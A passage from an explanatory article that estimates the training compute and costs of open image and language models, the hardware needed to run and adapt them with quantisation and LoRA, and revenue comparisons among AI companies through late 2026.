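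$$150{,}000 \times 3600 \times 3.12 \times 10^{14} \times 0.3 \approx 5 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

Epoch's database has the same figure. CompVis did not report the utilisation, so the true number could be quite different.

For language models there is a shortcut that needs no information about chips:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in training. Predicting a token takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, so the total is six. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, six times as much as Stable Diffusion.

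Ben Cottier, who has studied how AI capabilities spread between developers, used this ratio to help explain why rivals to DALL-E 2 appeared so much faster than rivals to GPT-3. He added that the A100 did the same work for about a sixth of the cost of the V100, the older chip OpenAI used for GPT-3. Together, the two factors make Stable Diffusion about 36 times cheaper to train than GPT-3. That would put GPT-3's training cost between $12 million and $22 million, above Gil's guess of up to $10 million.

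### Why compressed pictures are cheaper to learn from

Epoch's worked example is OpenAI's ImageGPT, a 2020 model that generated images one pixel at a time, much as a language model generates text. Training one version took about 2,500 V100-days, or $8.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. That is a sixth of Stable Diffusion's total, for images no larger than 64 pixels on a side.

For a 512 by 512 pixel image, Stable Diffusion's compression cuts the number of positions the denoising network has to process by a factor of 64, from 262,144 to 4,096. Computation in most layers falls by the same factor because it grows in proportion to the number of positions. Attention layers compare every position with every other, so their computation grows with the square of that number and falls by a factor of 64 times 64.

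The developer still has to compress every training picture, but can do it once and store the results. Databricks, a software company that trained its own version of Stable Diffusion, found that this sped up training only somewhat but saved a more useful amount of memory. Each A100 could process 16 pictures at a time instead of 8 because it no longer had to hold the compressor and the text encoder. Stable Diffusion also fits on a single chip, whereas developers have to split language models with more than about ten billion weights across many chips, and exchanging data between them slows training.

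Many newer image generators are transformers, the type of network behind language models, and the rule of six works for them too if patches of the picture are counted as tokens. In a common design, the compressed grid of a 256-pixel picture becomes 256 patches and that of a 1,024-pixel picture becomes 4,096. Training a model with six billion weights on one small picture then takes about $9 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP, and training it on one large picture takes at least 16 times as much. Developers therefore start with small pictures and move to large ones late in training, when the model can already draw the overall shape of a dog and mainly needs to learn details such as fur.

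### Three bills worked out

DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese language model that had almost matched GPT-4o by the end of 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Developers call this design a mixture of experts, and only the weights in use count towards the bill. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times 37 \times 10^{9} \times 14.8 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

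Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, uses all its weights for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion:

$$6 \times 405 \times 10^{9} \times 15.6 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and Meta reported 30.84 million on H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. At a peak of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second per chip, the arithmetic estimates imply a utilisation of about a third for both models, which is plausible and supports the estimates. By these estimates, DeepSeek-V3 took about 65 times as much arithmetic as Stable Diffusion, and Llama 3.1 405B about 750 times as much.

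The comparison that seems to more than confirm Gil's claim is unfair, because it sets an image model from 2022 against language models from 2024. Two other models allow fairer comparisons. The largest LLaMA model came out six months after Stable Diffusion and was trained on the same A100 chips. Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025) describes an image generator with six billion weights, trained on the same H800 chips as DeepSeek-V3. The last column below assumes a flat $2 per GPU-hour, as Alibaba and DeepSeek both did.

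| Model | Kind | Released | GPU-hours | FLOP | Bill at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 | Image | August 2022 | 150,000 (A100) | $5 \times 10^{22}$ | $0.3 million |
| LLaMA 65B | Language | February 2023 | 1.02 million (A100) | $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.0 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Language | July 2024 | 30.84 million (H100) | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | $61.7 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language | December 2024 | 2.79 million (H800) | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $5.6 million |
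| Z-Image | Image | November 2025 | 314,000 (H800) | about $3 \times 10^{23}$ | $0.6 million |

LLaMA took about seven times as many hours to train as Stable Diffusion, and DeepSeek-V3 took about nine times as many as Z-Image. The gap between the two language models of 2024 was larger. Llama 3.1 405B took eleven times as many hours as DeepSeek-V3, almost entirely because it uses eleven times as many weights per token, and it was not a better model. A model's design can therefore affect training hours more than whether it generates images or text.

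### How cheap an image model can get

Between 2023 and 2024, three research teams tried to find out how little it could cost to train an image generator. *Würstchen* (Pernias, Rampas and colleagues, 2023) compresses pictures by a factor of 42 on each side, compared with 8 for Stable Diffusion, so a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture becomes a 24 by 24 grid. One network learns to generate this grid from the description, and others fill in the detail. Training the first network, which is the expensive part, took 24,602 A100-hours, compared with 200,000 for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

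In *PixArt-α*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023) kept the usual compression but changed the order of training. Their model first learned what objects look like from a labelled photo collection, then learned to connect words with pictures, and finally trained on a small set of attractive images. Web captions are often useless for training (a file name, say, or the name of a shop), so they replaced them with detailed descriptions written by a vision-language model, a language model that can also take in pictures. Training took about 18,000 A100-hours and cost about $28,400.

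The lowest figure is $1,890, reported in *Stretching Each Dollar* by Sehwag, Kong and colleagues (2024) for training a model with 1.16 billion weights. During most of the training, they hid up to three quarters of each picture's patches, which cut the main network's work to as little as a quarter. Hiding that much would normally destroy too much information, so they added a small network that let the patches share information before most of them were hidden. Training took less than three days on eight H100s.

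These models competed with image generators from about 2022 and 2023, not with the leaders of their own time. This fits Gil's remark that an older generation becomes cheap to reproduce. He expected the price to fall tenfold in one generation, but here it fell more than a hundredfold in two years.

An even weaker model may be enough for a study. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image models from scratch 21 times to investigate how unsafe pictures in the training data affect what a generator produces. The runs took about 2,581 H100-hours in total, which at $2 an hour comes to roughly $250 per run. Each run had 100,000 steps with 256 pictures per step, or 25.6 million pictures, counting repeats. Stable Diffusion's training covered about 2.4 billion, almost a hundred times as many.

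Z-Image's bill is more informative because Alibaba meant the model to compete with current ones. It breaks down as follows:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 256-pixel pictures | 147,500 | $295,000 |
| Pre-training at all sizes, including picture editing | 142,500 | $285,000 |
| Post-training | 24,000 | $48,000 |
| Total | 314,000 | $628,000 |

Training Z-Image cost almost exactly what Mostaque had quoted for Stable Diffusion three years earlier. The same money bought three to eight times as much arithmetic, depending on utilisation, and a far better model. Alibaba's developers wrote that Z-Image rivals top commercial systems, but in public votes FLUX.2 dev, released the same month, was the best open image model through the following May.

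FLUX.2 dev has 32 billion weights, compared with Z-Image's six billion. Training FLUX.2 dev on the same pictures as Z-Image, with the same efficiency, would have cost about $3.3 million. Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, reportedly cost around $10 million. Both figures are within the range Gil gave for future image models, hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of dollars.

Post-training, in which developers tune an already trained model to follow instructions and please its users, made up only 8% of Z-Image's training cost. Individual stages of post-training can cost very little. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) examined reinforcement learning that rewards Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for pictures with the right objects in the right places. One such run took about 2,000 hours on a chip comparable to the A100. A newer method reached a high score on the same test after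 about 90 H100-hours, which cost less than $200.

### Language bills up to 2026

The disclosed costs of training open language models stopped rising after Llama 3.1. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, uses 32 billion weights per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open models it released in August 2025, which comes to about $4 million. Kimi K3 may well have cost more, but its total of 2.8 trillion weights is little evidence by itself, because the cost depends on how many weights the model uses per token and how much text it was trained on.

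Closed developers disclose much less, so Epoch AI has had to infer which models were trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, partly from their test scores. If a model's training compute was undisclosed and it did as well as the weakest models known to be above that threshold, such as the original GPT-4, Epoch treated it as a candidate for being above the threshold too. This method assumes that good scores require a lot of compute, but DeepSeek-V3 performed far better than the original GPT-4 and was trained with less than a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

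In December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a rare first-hand figure for training compute. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), credited rapid progress in algorithms and argued that the amount of training compute is no longer enough to indicate what a model can do. He was responding, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories should slow down together at agreed thresholds.

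In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) passed on a clarification that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He also lowered his estimate for the middle-sized Opus 4 models from 50,000 H100s' worth of computing to 25,000.

A training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP uses less than three times the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Under the assumptions Epoch AI uses for such estimates, a utilisation of 15–35% and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost between $120 million and $560 million on chips like the H100, and less on newer ones. Gil expected some later generation to cost a billion dollars, but almost four years later, most Claude models still cost less than that.

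At least one run elsewhere, a large one by OpenAI, may have reached it. Epoch AI assumed that run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of those ranges and the low price per GPU-hour give a cost of $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. The values are unlikely to be all low or all high, and middle values give about $400 million.

The formula $6ND$ has also become a worse guide to ability. It covers pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but language models now gain much of their skill afterwards, through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In an example Radar Digital gave from Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3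 but scored lower, with 137 compared with 149.

This later stage can be cheap for a developer who already has a strong base model. DeepSeek reported that turning DeepSeek-V3 into its reasoning model R1 cost $294,000. But each operation costs more than in pre-training, because the model has to write long attempts at every problem, which chips do less efficiently. Epoch assumes a utilisation of only 5–20% for this stage, so the same number of FLOP costs about twice as much as in pre-training.

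### Costs missing from the published figures

All these figures cover only the final training run. DeepSeek stated that its $5.6 million excluded earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, methods and data. Alibaba described Z-Image's $628,000 as the cost of the full training workflow, but the breakdown lists only the three stages of the final model, not the experiments needed to develop them. The figures also leave out salaries. Ten engineers paid $150,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, more than twice Z-Image's reported training cost.

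Counting only the final training run leaves out a lot of spending at a large company. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would cost about $190 million under mid-range assumptions, or about 2% of that total. Much of the rest presumably goes to serving customers, but some goes to the research that produced the algorithms that keep Anthropic's final runs so small. If someone has published the method, a competitor can repeat only the final run and save most of the money.

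Data is another hidden cost. CompVis trained Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B, a free list of billions of captioned pictures on the web. Alibaba used large internal collections of copyrighted pictures for Z-Image, and the bill does not include their cost. Its developers also trained separate models to detect blur and watermarks, to judge beauty based on ratings from professional annotators, and to filter out AI-generated pictures. Removing duplicates cost little, since eight H800s could process a billion pictures in about eight hours for around $130.

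Captions are more expensive. A vision-language model wrote several for each of Z-Image's training pictures, from short tags to long descriptions, and Alibaba did not say what they cost. *No Safe Dose* offers a rough guide. It reports that a model with seven billion weights took about 370 H100-hours to check 7.94 million pictures for unsafe content. At that rate, a billion pictures would take 47,000 H100-hours and cost $93,000, or 15% of Z-Image's bill. Writing a long description probably takes longer than a safety check, so the share could be considerably higher.

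Image developers also save compute by reusing models that others have trained. Stable Diffusion's text encoder, the part that turns descriptions into numbers, came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. OpenAI trained that version of CLIP on 256 V100s for 12 days, or about $10^{22}$ FLOP at 30% utilisation. Including that compute would raise Stable Diffusion's total by a fifth.

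For Z-Image the borrowed part is bigger than the model itself. Its text encoder is Qwen3-4B, a small open language model that Alibaba had released earlier. If Qwen3-4B trained on all 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for the Qwen3 family, it took

$$6 \times 4 \times 10^{9} \times 36 \times 10^{12} \approx 8.6 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

which is two to five times as much as Z-Image's own training. Alibaba had already paid for it, and anybody else can download it for nothing, so leaving it out is fair if the question is what the next image developer has to spend. It is misleading if the question is whether pictures are intrinsically cheaper to learn than text. Part of what makes Z-Image cheap is that a language model had already done the reading.

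Some image developers also train on pictures made by other generators. *Stretching Each Dollar* used synthetic pictures alongside real ones. Z-Image's developers avoided this shortcut, which they called common among academics with small budgets, because a model trained on other models' output may inherit their errors and never learn to do anything they can't. When language developers train on text from stronger models, their bills also understate the full cost, though nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

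### Whether images really are cheaper

Gil was right that a usable image generator costs less to train than a usable language model, but the difference is now small in absolute terms. Z-Image cost $0.6 million. Qwen3-4B, which runs as a chatbot on a laptop, would cost about $1.6 million by the same calculation. Models that meet an older standard cost much less. JetMoE, a language model trained in 2024 for under $100,000, beat Meta's Llama 2 7B from the year before. Image generators of similarly dated quality have cost $28,400 and even $1,890. The cheapest image generators still cost far less than the cheapest language models, but a university group or a small company could pay for any of these.

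The difference matters more for open developers who want to stay close to the leading language models. They need a training run at least on the scale of DeepSeek-V3's, plus the research behind it. The cost of staff, experiments and the chips to run them on better explains why so few companies produce strong open base models than the price of the final run, since a start-up can raise $5.6 million. Gil's warning that start-ups would need a rich backer still seems right for those other costs.

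OpenAI and Google have not disclosed what they spent to train their leading image generators, GPT Image 2.5 and Nano Banana Pro. Nano Banana Pro is the image version of Gemini 3 Pro, so its cost also depends on whether Gemini's training is counted. The extra training for images may well have cost a small fraction of what Gemini did, in which case image generation remains cheap for Google. A newcomer without a language model of that quality would have to build or borrow one first. If that expense is included, the best image generator costs more than the language model it is built on. Gil treated image generators and language models as separate products with separate budgets, which was accurate for Stable Diffusion and GPT-3.

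## Comparing what it takes to run and adapt a released model

A developer pays for training once, but everyone who downloads the model needs a machine that can hold it. The mixture-of-experts design that made DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 cheap to train doesn't reduce the storage they need, because each new token may require different weights.

### Memory and quantisation

The weights alone take up

$$\text{memory} = \text{number of weights} \times \text{bytes per weight}$$

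Developers usually work with model weights stored as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. FLUX 3 Image Klein, the small image generator from October 2026, has 5.6 billion weights and so needs 11.2 GB. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 500 times as many, and would need 5.6 TB.

Quantisation means storing each number in fewer bits. In a typical 4-bit format, a small group of weights shares a scale and each weight moves to the nearest of 16 levels on it, which cuts the memory to about a quarter. The rounding makes the model slightly worse unless its developers plan for it. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company simulated the rounding throughout fine-tuning, so that the model learned to work with rounded weights, and then released it in 4 bits:

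$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} = 1.4 \text{ TB}$$

The actual files take 1.56 TB, according to MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster*, because they also store the scales and keep some parts of the model at 16 bits.

| Model | Kind | Weights | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | Image | 5.6 billion | 11.2 GB | 5.6 GB | 2.8 GB |
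| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Image | 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| FLUX.2 dev | Image | 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Language | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Kimi K3 | Language | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

These memory figures are minimums. The image figures leave out the text encoder, and a guide from the University of Virginia (2026) puts the 4-billion-weight FLUX.2 klein at about 13 GB in 16 bits, compared with the formula's 8 GB. A language model also has to store intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation, so longer conversations need more memory.

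Qwen-Image-2.1, the best open image model in the September ranking, fits on a good gaming card, and Black Forest Labs offers an 8-bit version of Klein for cards with only 8 GB. K3 is far too large for any gaming card. Featherless, a company that rents out access to K3, considers an 861 GB version, at about 2.5 bits per weight, the smallest one worth using. Even that version fills a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Featherless's arithmetic is right, though the company has an interest in making home use sound hard.

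### Why big language models are slow at home

K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, or 52 GB in 4 bits, and the computer has to read all of them from memory before it can produce the next one. This sets a speed limit:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory speed}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

Ordinary server memory that delivers 576 GB a second therefore can't exceed 11 tokens a second, and Featherless expects much less in practice.

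An image generator reads its weights once per denoising step and applies them to the whole picture. The fast version of Klein takes 16 steps, so at 8 bits it reads about 90 GB per picture, less than K3 reads for two tokens. Klein's speed depends mostly on how fast the hardware does arithmetic, which gaming cards are very good at. Black Forest Labs reports about 4 seconds per picture on Nvidia's RTX 5090 and under 9 on the cheaper RTX 4070.

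Enthusiasts have run trillion-weight language models at home anyway. In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling (2025) linked four Apple desktop computers to run Kimi K2 Thinking, which has one trillion weights. Apple had lent him the machines, and he wrote that he couldn't justify buying them. According to MindStudio, Alex Ziskind ran an 817 GB version of K3 on four larger Apple desktops that cost about $16,000 each.

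Others used Optane, a discontinued Intel memory that is slower than ordinary memory but cheap second-hand. *768GB of cheap Intel Optane DIMM memory sticks* (Tom's Hardware) described such a machine running Kimi K2.5, and *Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* (Downing, 2026) described one for K3.

The cheapest approach leaves most of the model on disk. Each layer of K3 has 896 blocks of weights, called experts, and uses 16 for each token. A program can keep the parts that every token needs in memory and fetch the chosen experts when they are needed. Willison (2026) reported that someone had run Kimi K2.5 this way on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. Developers at SQLite Cloud reported on Moonshot AI's page for K3 that they had run it on a laptop with 64 GB after compressing the experts' weights to 3 bits each. Their program fetches about 17 GB per token, and reading from disk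 takes more than half the time.

| Model | Machine | Tokens per second | Time for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Four Mac Studios, just under $40,000 | about 30 | 17 seconds |
| Kimi K2.5 | Optane workstation, one RTX 3060 | about 4 | 2 minutes |
| Kimi K2.5 | Mac with 128 GB | about 1.7 | 5 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | Four Mac Studios, about $64,000 | 14.7 | 34 seconds |
| Kimi K3 | Optane server, two RTX 3090s | 3.11 | 3 minutes |
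| Kimi K3 | MacBook Pro with 64 GB | about 0.33 | 25 minutes |

K3 always reasons before it answers, and generating the reasoning tokens lengthens the wait. Ziskind's cluster took about four hours to build a web application that closed models on a cloud service finished in 15 minutes.

### Small language models on ordinary computers

None of this applies to small language models. Qwen3.8-27B needs 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and Willison was running it on his laptop in November 2026. It received more than 13,000 likes in its first month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, a record according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's autumn survey.

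Mixture-of-experts models can be very fast at this size. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* tested one, released on 3 December 2026, that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights per token. The model generated 127 tokens a second on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, and 34 on an RTX 3060 with 12 GB of memory. The download is 35 GB, but 11.5 GB of that is a lookup table that can stay in ordinary memory or on disk.

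FLUX.2 dev needs the same class of card, since the University of Virginia estimates that it takes 18 to 20 GB of memory in 4 bits. The hardware required therefore depends on a model's size, whether it generates images or text. But an individual who uses a small model gives up less quality with images than with text. A 7-billion-weight image model is about as good as open image models get, whereas a language model that fits on a laptop is well behind the best open ones.

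### How LoRA works

Both kinds of model consist largely of matrices, grids of weights that multiply whatever passes through them. Full fine-tuning changes every number in a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and learns a correction, the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, so there are $r(d+k)$ numbers to train. For a matrix of 3,072 by 3,072 and $r = 16$,

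$$\frac{16 \times (3072 + 3072)}{3072 \times 3072} = \frac{98{,}304}{9{,}437{,}184} \approx 1\%$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent ways the correction can change the layer's output. The method works well when a new style or task needs only a few of these. Edward Hu and colleagues introduced the method for language models in 2022, and papers on image generators, such as *LegoDiffusion* (2026), now cite their work too.

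At 16 bits per number, the correction for this matrix takes 0.2 MB. Adapting 200 such matrices would take about 39 MB, within the 10 to 100 MB that the University of Virginia gives as typical for an image adapter. A full fine-tuned copy of Klein would take 11.2 GB, nearly 300 times as much.

Training also takes less memory. A common method needs about 16 bytes for every weight it changes, to hold the weight, the direction in which to adjust it and running averages of earlier adjustments. Training all of Klein this way takes about 90 GB. Training only 1% as many numbers takes about 12 GB, mostly for the frozen weights, plus working memory for the pictures.

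Adapter files are small, which made variants easy to share. Anyone with the base model can download a new style in seconds and keep hundreds. *ServerlessT2I* (2026) explains that the program uses an adapter to change the base model's weights before it starts generating, so there is no second model to run. Users can also combine two adapters, perhaps one for a character and one for a drawing style, although the two sometimes interfere. People also make adapters that depict real individuals.

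An adapter only fits the base model it was made for. This helps explain why Stable Diffusion 1.5, which runs in about 4 GB of memory, is still in use. It has more variants than any other image generator, according to the University of Virginia's guide, and a user who moves to a newer model loses them. The leaked Google memo described the same loss when a model is retrained from scratch.

Someone adapting K3 with LoRA trains comparatively few parameters but still has to fit the base model's 1.4 TB of frozen weights on their machines. The people who can adapt a model are therefore mostly those who can run it.

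### How many people adapt each kind

Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million public models by the end of November 2026, and over 170,000 of them were derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to 凤凰网. According to a summer report quoted by Constellation Research (2026), Qwen had 151,448 derivatives, 4.7 times as many as Llama, and 180 to 210 new ones appeared each day. Qwen is mainly a family of language models, so people are adapting language models on a large scale.

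It is much harder to establish whether people adapt language models more than image models. A derivative may be a fine-tuned model, an adapter or a quantised copy, and one person can upload hundreds. The third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, was Unsloth, a community account that publishes models in quantised and ready-to-fine-tune versions. Hugging Face's totals also leave out image adapters shared on specialised sites such as Civitai. These figures don't show that more people adapt language models, but they also don't support the common impression that adaptation is mainly an image hobby.

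Most variants have hardly any users. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), another Chinese account of the summer report, notes that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Some variants become starting points for others. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps removed from an original, such as a quantised copy of a fine-tuned model.

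Downloads also favour small models. Among models of known size, those with under a billion weights received 83% of downloads, while those with over 100 billion, which include the open models closest to the closed leaders, received 1%. Many of the smallest are presumably classifiers and search tools that software fetches automatically, so the 83% is weak evidence about chatbots. But Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 750 million downloads that year for Qwen2.5 language models with at most 7 billion weights.

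### What individuals, firms and hosts gain

An individual who wants to generate pictures gets nearly all the benefits expected of open release. They can privately run a model close to the best open one, on hardware they may already own, and adapt it cheaply. Running it themselves can also save money. Black Forest Labs charges from $0.009 per picture for Klein through its own service. At that price, an RTX 4070, which cost $599 at launch, could produce $599 worth of pictures in about a week of continuous use, ignoring electricity.

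The same calculation gives a very different result for language models. Running nonstop for a year, Ziskind's cluster would generate about 460 million tokens. That many tokens would cost about $2,000 from GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, at the $4.40 per million that 凤凰网 gives. They would cost $23,000 at the $50 per million listed for Claude Fable 5, so the $64,000 cluster would take almost three years to pay for itself even compared with an expensive closed model. A small language model gives an individual a free, private assistant, but there is little reason beyond privacy or curiosity to run a large one at home.

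Firms that run a released model themselves can keep confidential data in-house and use the model for as long as they like. OpenAI scheduled DALL-E 3 for removal from its developer service in May 2026, while anyone with a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 can go on using it. For images, a workstation and an adapter trained on the firm's own products are often enough, provided the licence allows commercial use. To run a language model like K3, a firm needs a server like those Dell sells with Nvidia's B300 chips, or a hosting company.

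A firm that rents hosting still has more freedom than one that uses a closed model, because it can move the same weights to another host. It should retest them when it moves, since Artificial Analysis found that gpt-oss-120b performed inconsistently across hosts (Willison, 2025). Some firms also build on other companies' weights. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantised or converted versions of Chinese models.

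A cloud host can run large language models far more efficiently than any household because it can serve many customers each time it reads the weights. In a small-scale test by SQLite Cloud, processing 16 prompt tokens together took 2.35 times fewer reads than processing them one by one. K3 has 896 experts per layer, and keeping them all in use takes a lot of simultaneous traffic. The cloud company Thunder Compute reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving K3 to the public.

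Competition can lead hosts to pass some of the savings from that efficiency on to customers. Tunguz (2026), an investor, calculated in July that the median leading open language model cost about 15% less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% less. Hosts of image generators are in a weaker position, since many of their customers could do the same work on a gaming graphics card.

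## Finding out who earns money from open models

The leaked Google memo predicted that customers would not pay for closed models if free ones were comparable, and Gil predicted that language would bring in far more money than images. By late 2026 enough revenue figures were public to test both predictions, although companies calculate revenue differently and some of the image figures are third-party estimates.

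### Language revenue and image revenue

AI companies usually report a run rate, which is the revenue of a recent period extended to a full year. A company that took in $2 billion last month has a run rate of $24 billion. If sales are growing quickly, the run rate is well above the past year's revenue. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). But its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, including $17 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI's run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

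The two companies also count sales differently. When a customer pays $100 for an Anthropic model through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion widely reported for OpenAI in September was an attempt to apply Anthropic's method (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). The companies' combined run rate is about $131 billion as reported, or about $150 billion if both count the full price.

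Midjourney, whose models are closed, is probably the biggest company that specialises in images. *0融资、年赚34亿！AI生图王者首次出手，买下一家24人的AI占星公司* (2026), by the Chinese business reporter 晨阳, puts its annual revenue at $500 million. Latka (2026), a site that collects company revenue figures, lists the same number as an estimate from May 2025. The table compares Midjourney with OpenAI, using OpenAI's annual figures from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

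| Period | OpenAI | Midjourney | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion revenue | $300 million | 12 |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion revenue | $500 million (estimate) | 26 |
| Late 2026 | $50 billion run rate | $500 million (possibly out of date) | 100 |

Gil had put the gap at up to a few orders of magnitude in the very near term. A year or two later, the leading language company earned about one order of magnitude more than the leading image company, and the gap has since grown to about two. Magnific, which sells image tools, passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue in November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Magnific passes $300M ARR, eyes $1bn and its first outside funding*). Including more companies does not change the gap much, as OpenAI and Anthropic together have about 160 times the combined revenue of Midjourney and Magnific.

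The comparison overstates the gap because some of OpenAI's revenue comes from images. ChatGPT can make pictures, and OpenAI charges developers for its GPT Image models. If images accounted for 1% of OpenAI's run rate, that would be $500 million, as much as Midjourney's estimated total. But image revenue would have to be about $12 billion a year, fifteen times what Midjourney and Magnific earn, to bring the ratio down to ten. Gil was right about the direction of the gap, and by late 2026 he was roughly right about its size.

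He expected the money to come from language because businesses run on it, and that reason also holds up. About 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in the year to the end of September. Together they brought in at least $2.5 billion, five times Midjourney's estimated revenue.

### Profits and the forecast that nobody would pay

Such revenue has not made OpenAI profitable. *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses* (Edwards, 2026) puts its 2025 loss at $21 billion, or about $1.60 for every dollar it took in. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic has reportedly told investors that it made an operating profit in the second quarter, but that figure leaves out the shares it gives its staff. Anthropic has also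 committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and some contracts require payment even if it uses less than it ordered.

Midjourney reached $200 million in revenue with 40 employees and no outside investors, according to Clark's *‘He Doesn’t Need VC in His Life’*. It was reportedly profitable then, although it spent much of the revenue on more computing power, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney generates $200 million in revenue and adds Web support with v6*. It sells subscriptions from $10 a month and has no free tier, no advertising and no service for developers. So a market a hundredth the size of the language market can support a company that trains its own models, which matters more than Gil's ratio to a developer deciding whether to enter the image market.

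Midjourney's growth is also evidence against the Google researcher's forecast. According to Latka, its revenue rose from $50 million in December 2022 to $200 million in January 2024, while anyone could download Stable Diffusion for free. Midjourney stayed well ahead of the free models, whereas DALL-E 2 had lost its lead over them by the end of 2022, so customers had little reason to pay for it. In the memo, the researcher had treated DALL-E's decline as a sign that free image models beat closed ones.

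Customers have kept paying for language models too. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Throughout that time, the best open models were only a few months behind on public benchmarks. Businesses evidently value that lead, or qualities the benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability on long jobs.

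OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn, reportedly because its latest model disappointed customers and closed rivals were gaining ground. Anthropic's run rate rose from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October. Customers were apparently moving from one closed model to another, so OpenAI's flat revenue doesn't seem to show the memo's forecast coming true.

### How Stability AI ran short of money

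The licence Stability AI chose in August 2022 let any business use Stable Diffusion commercially for free. A design firm could run the model on its own machines, and a hosting company could sell access to it. The training run cost about $600,000, which a start-up with investors could afford. But Stability AI also had to pay its staff and rent chips for its other models, and according to press reports its computing bills in 2023 were several times its revenue.

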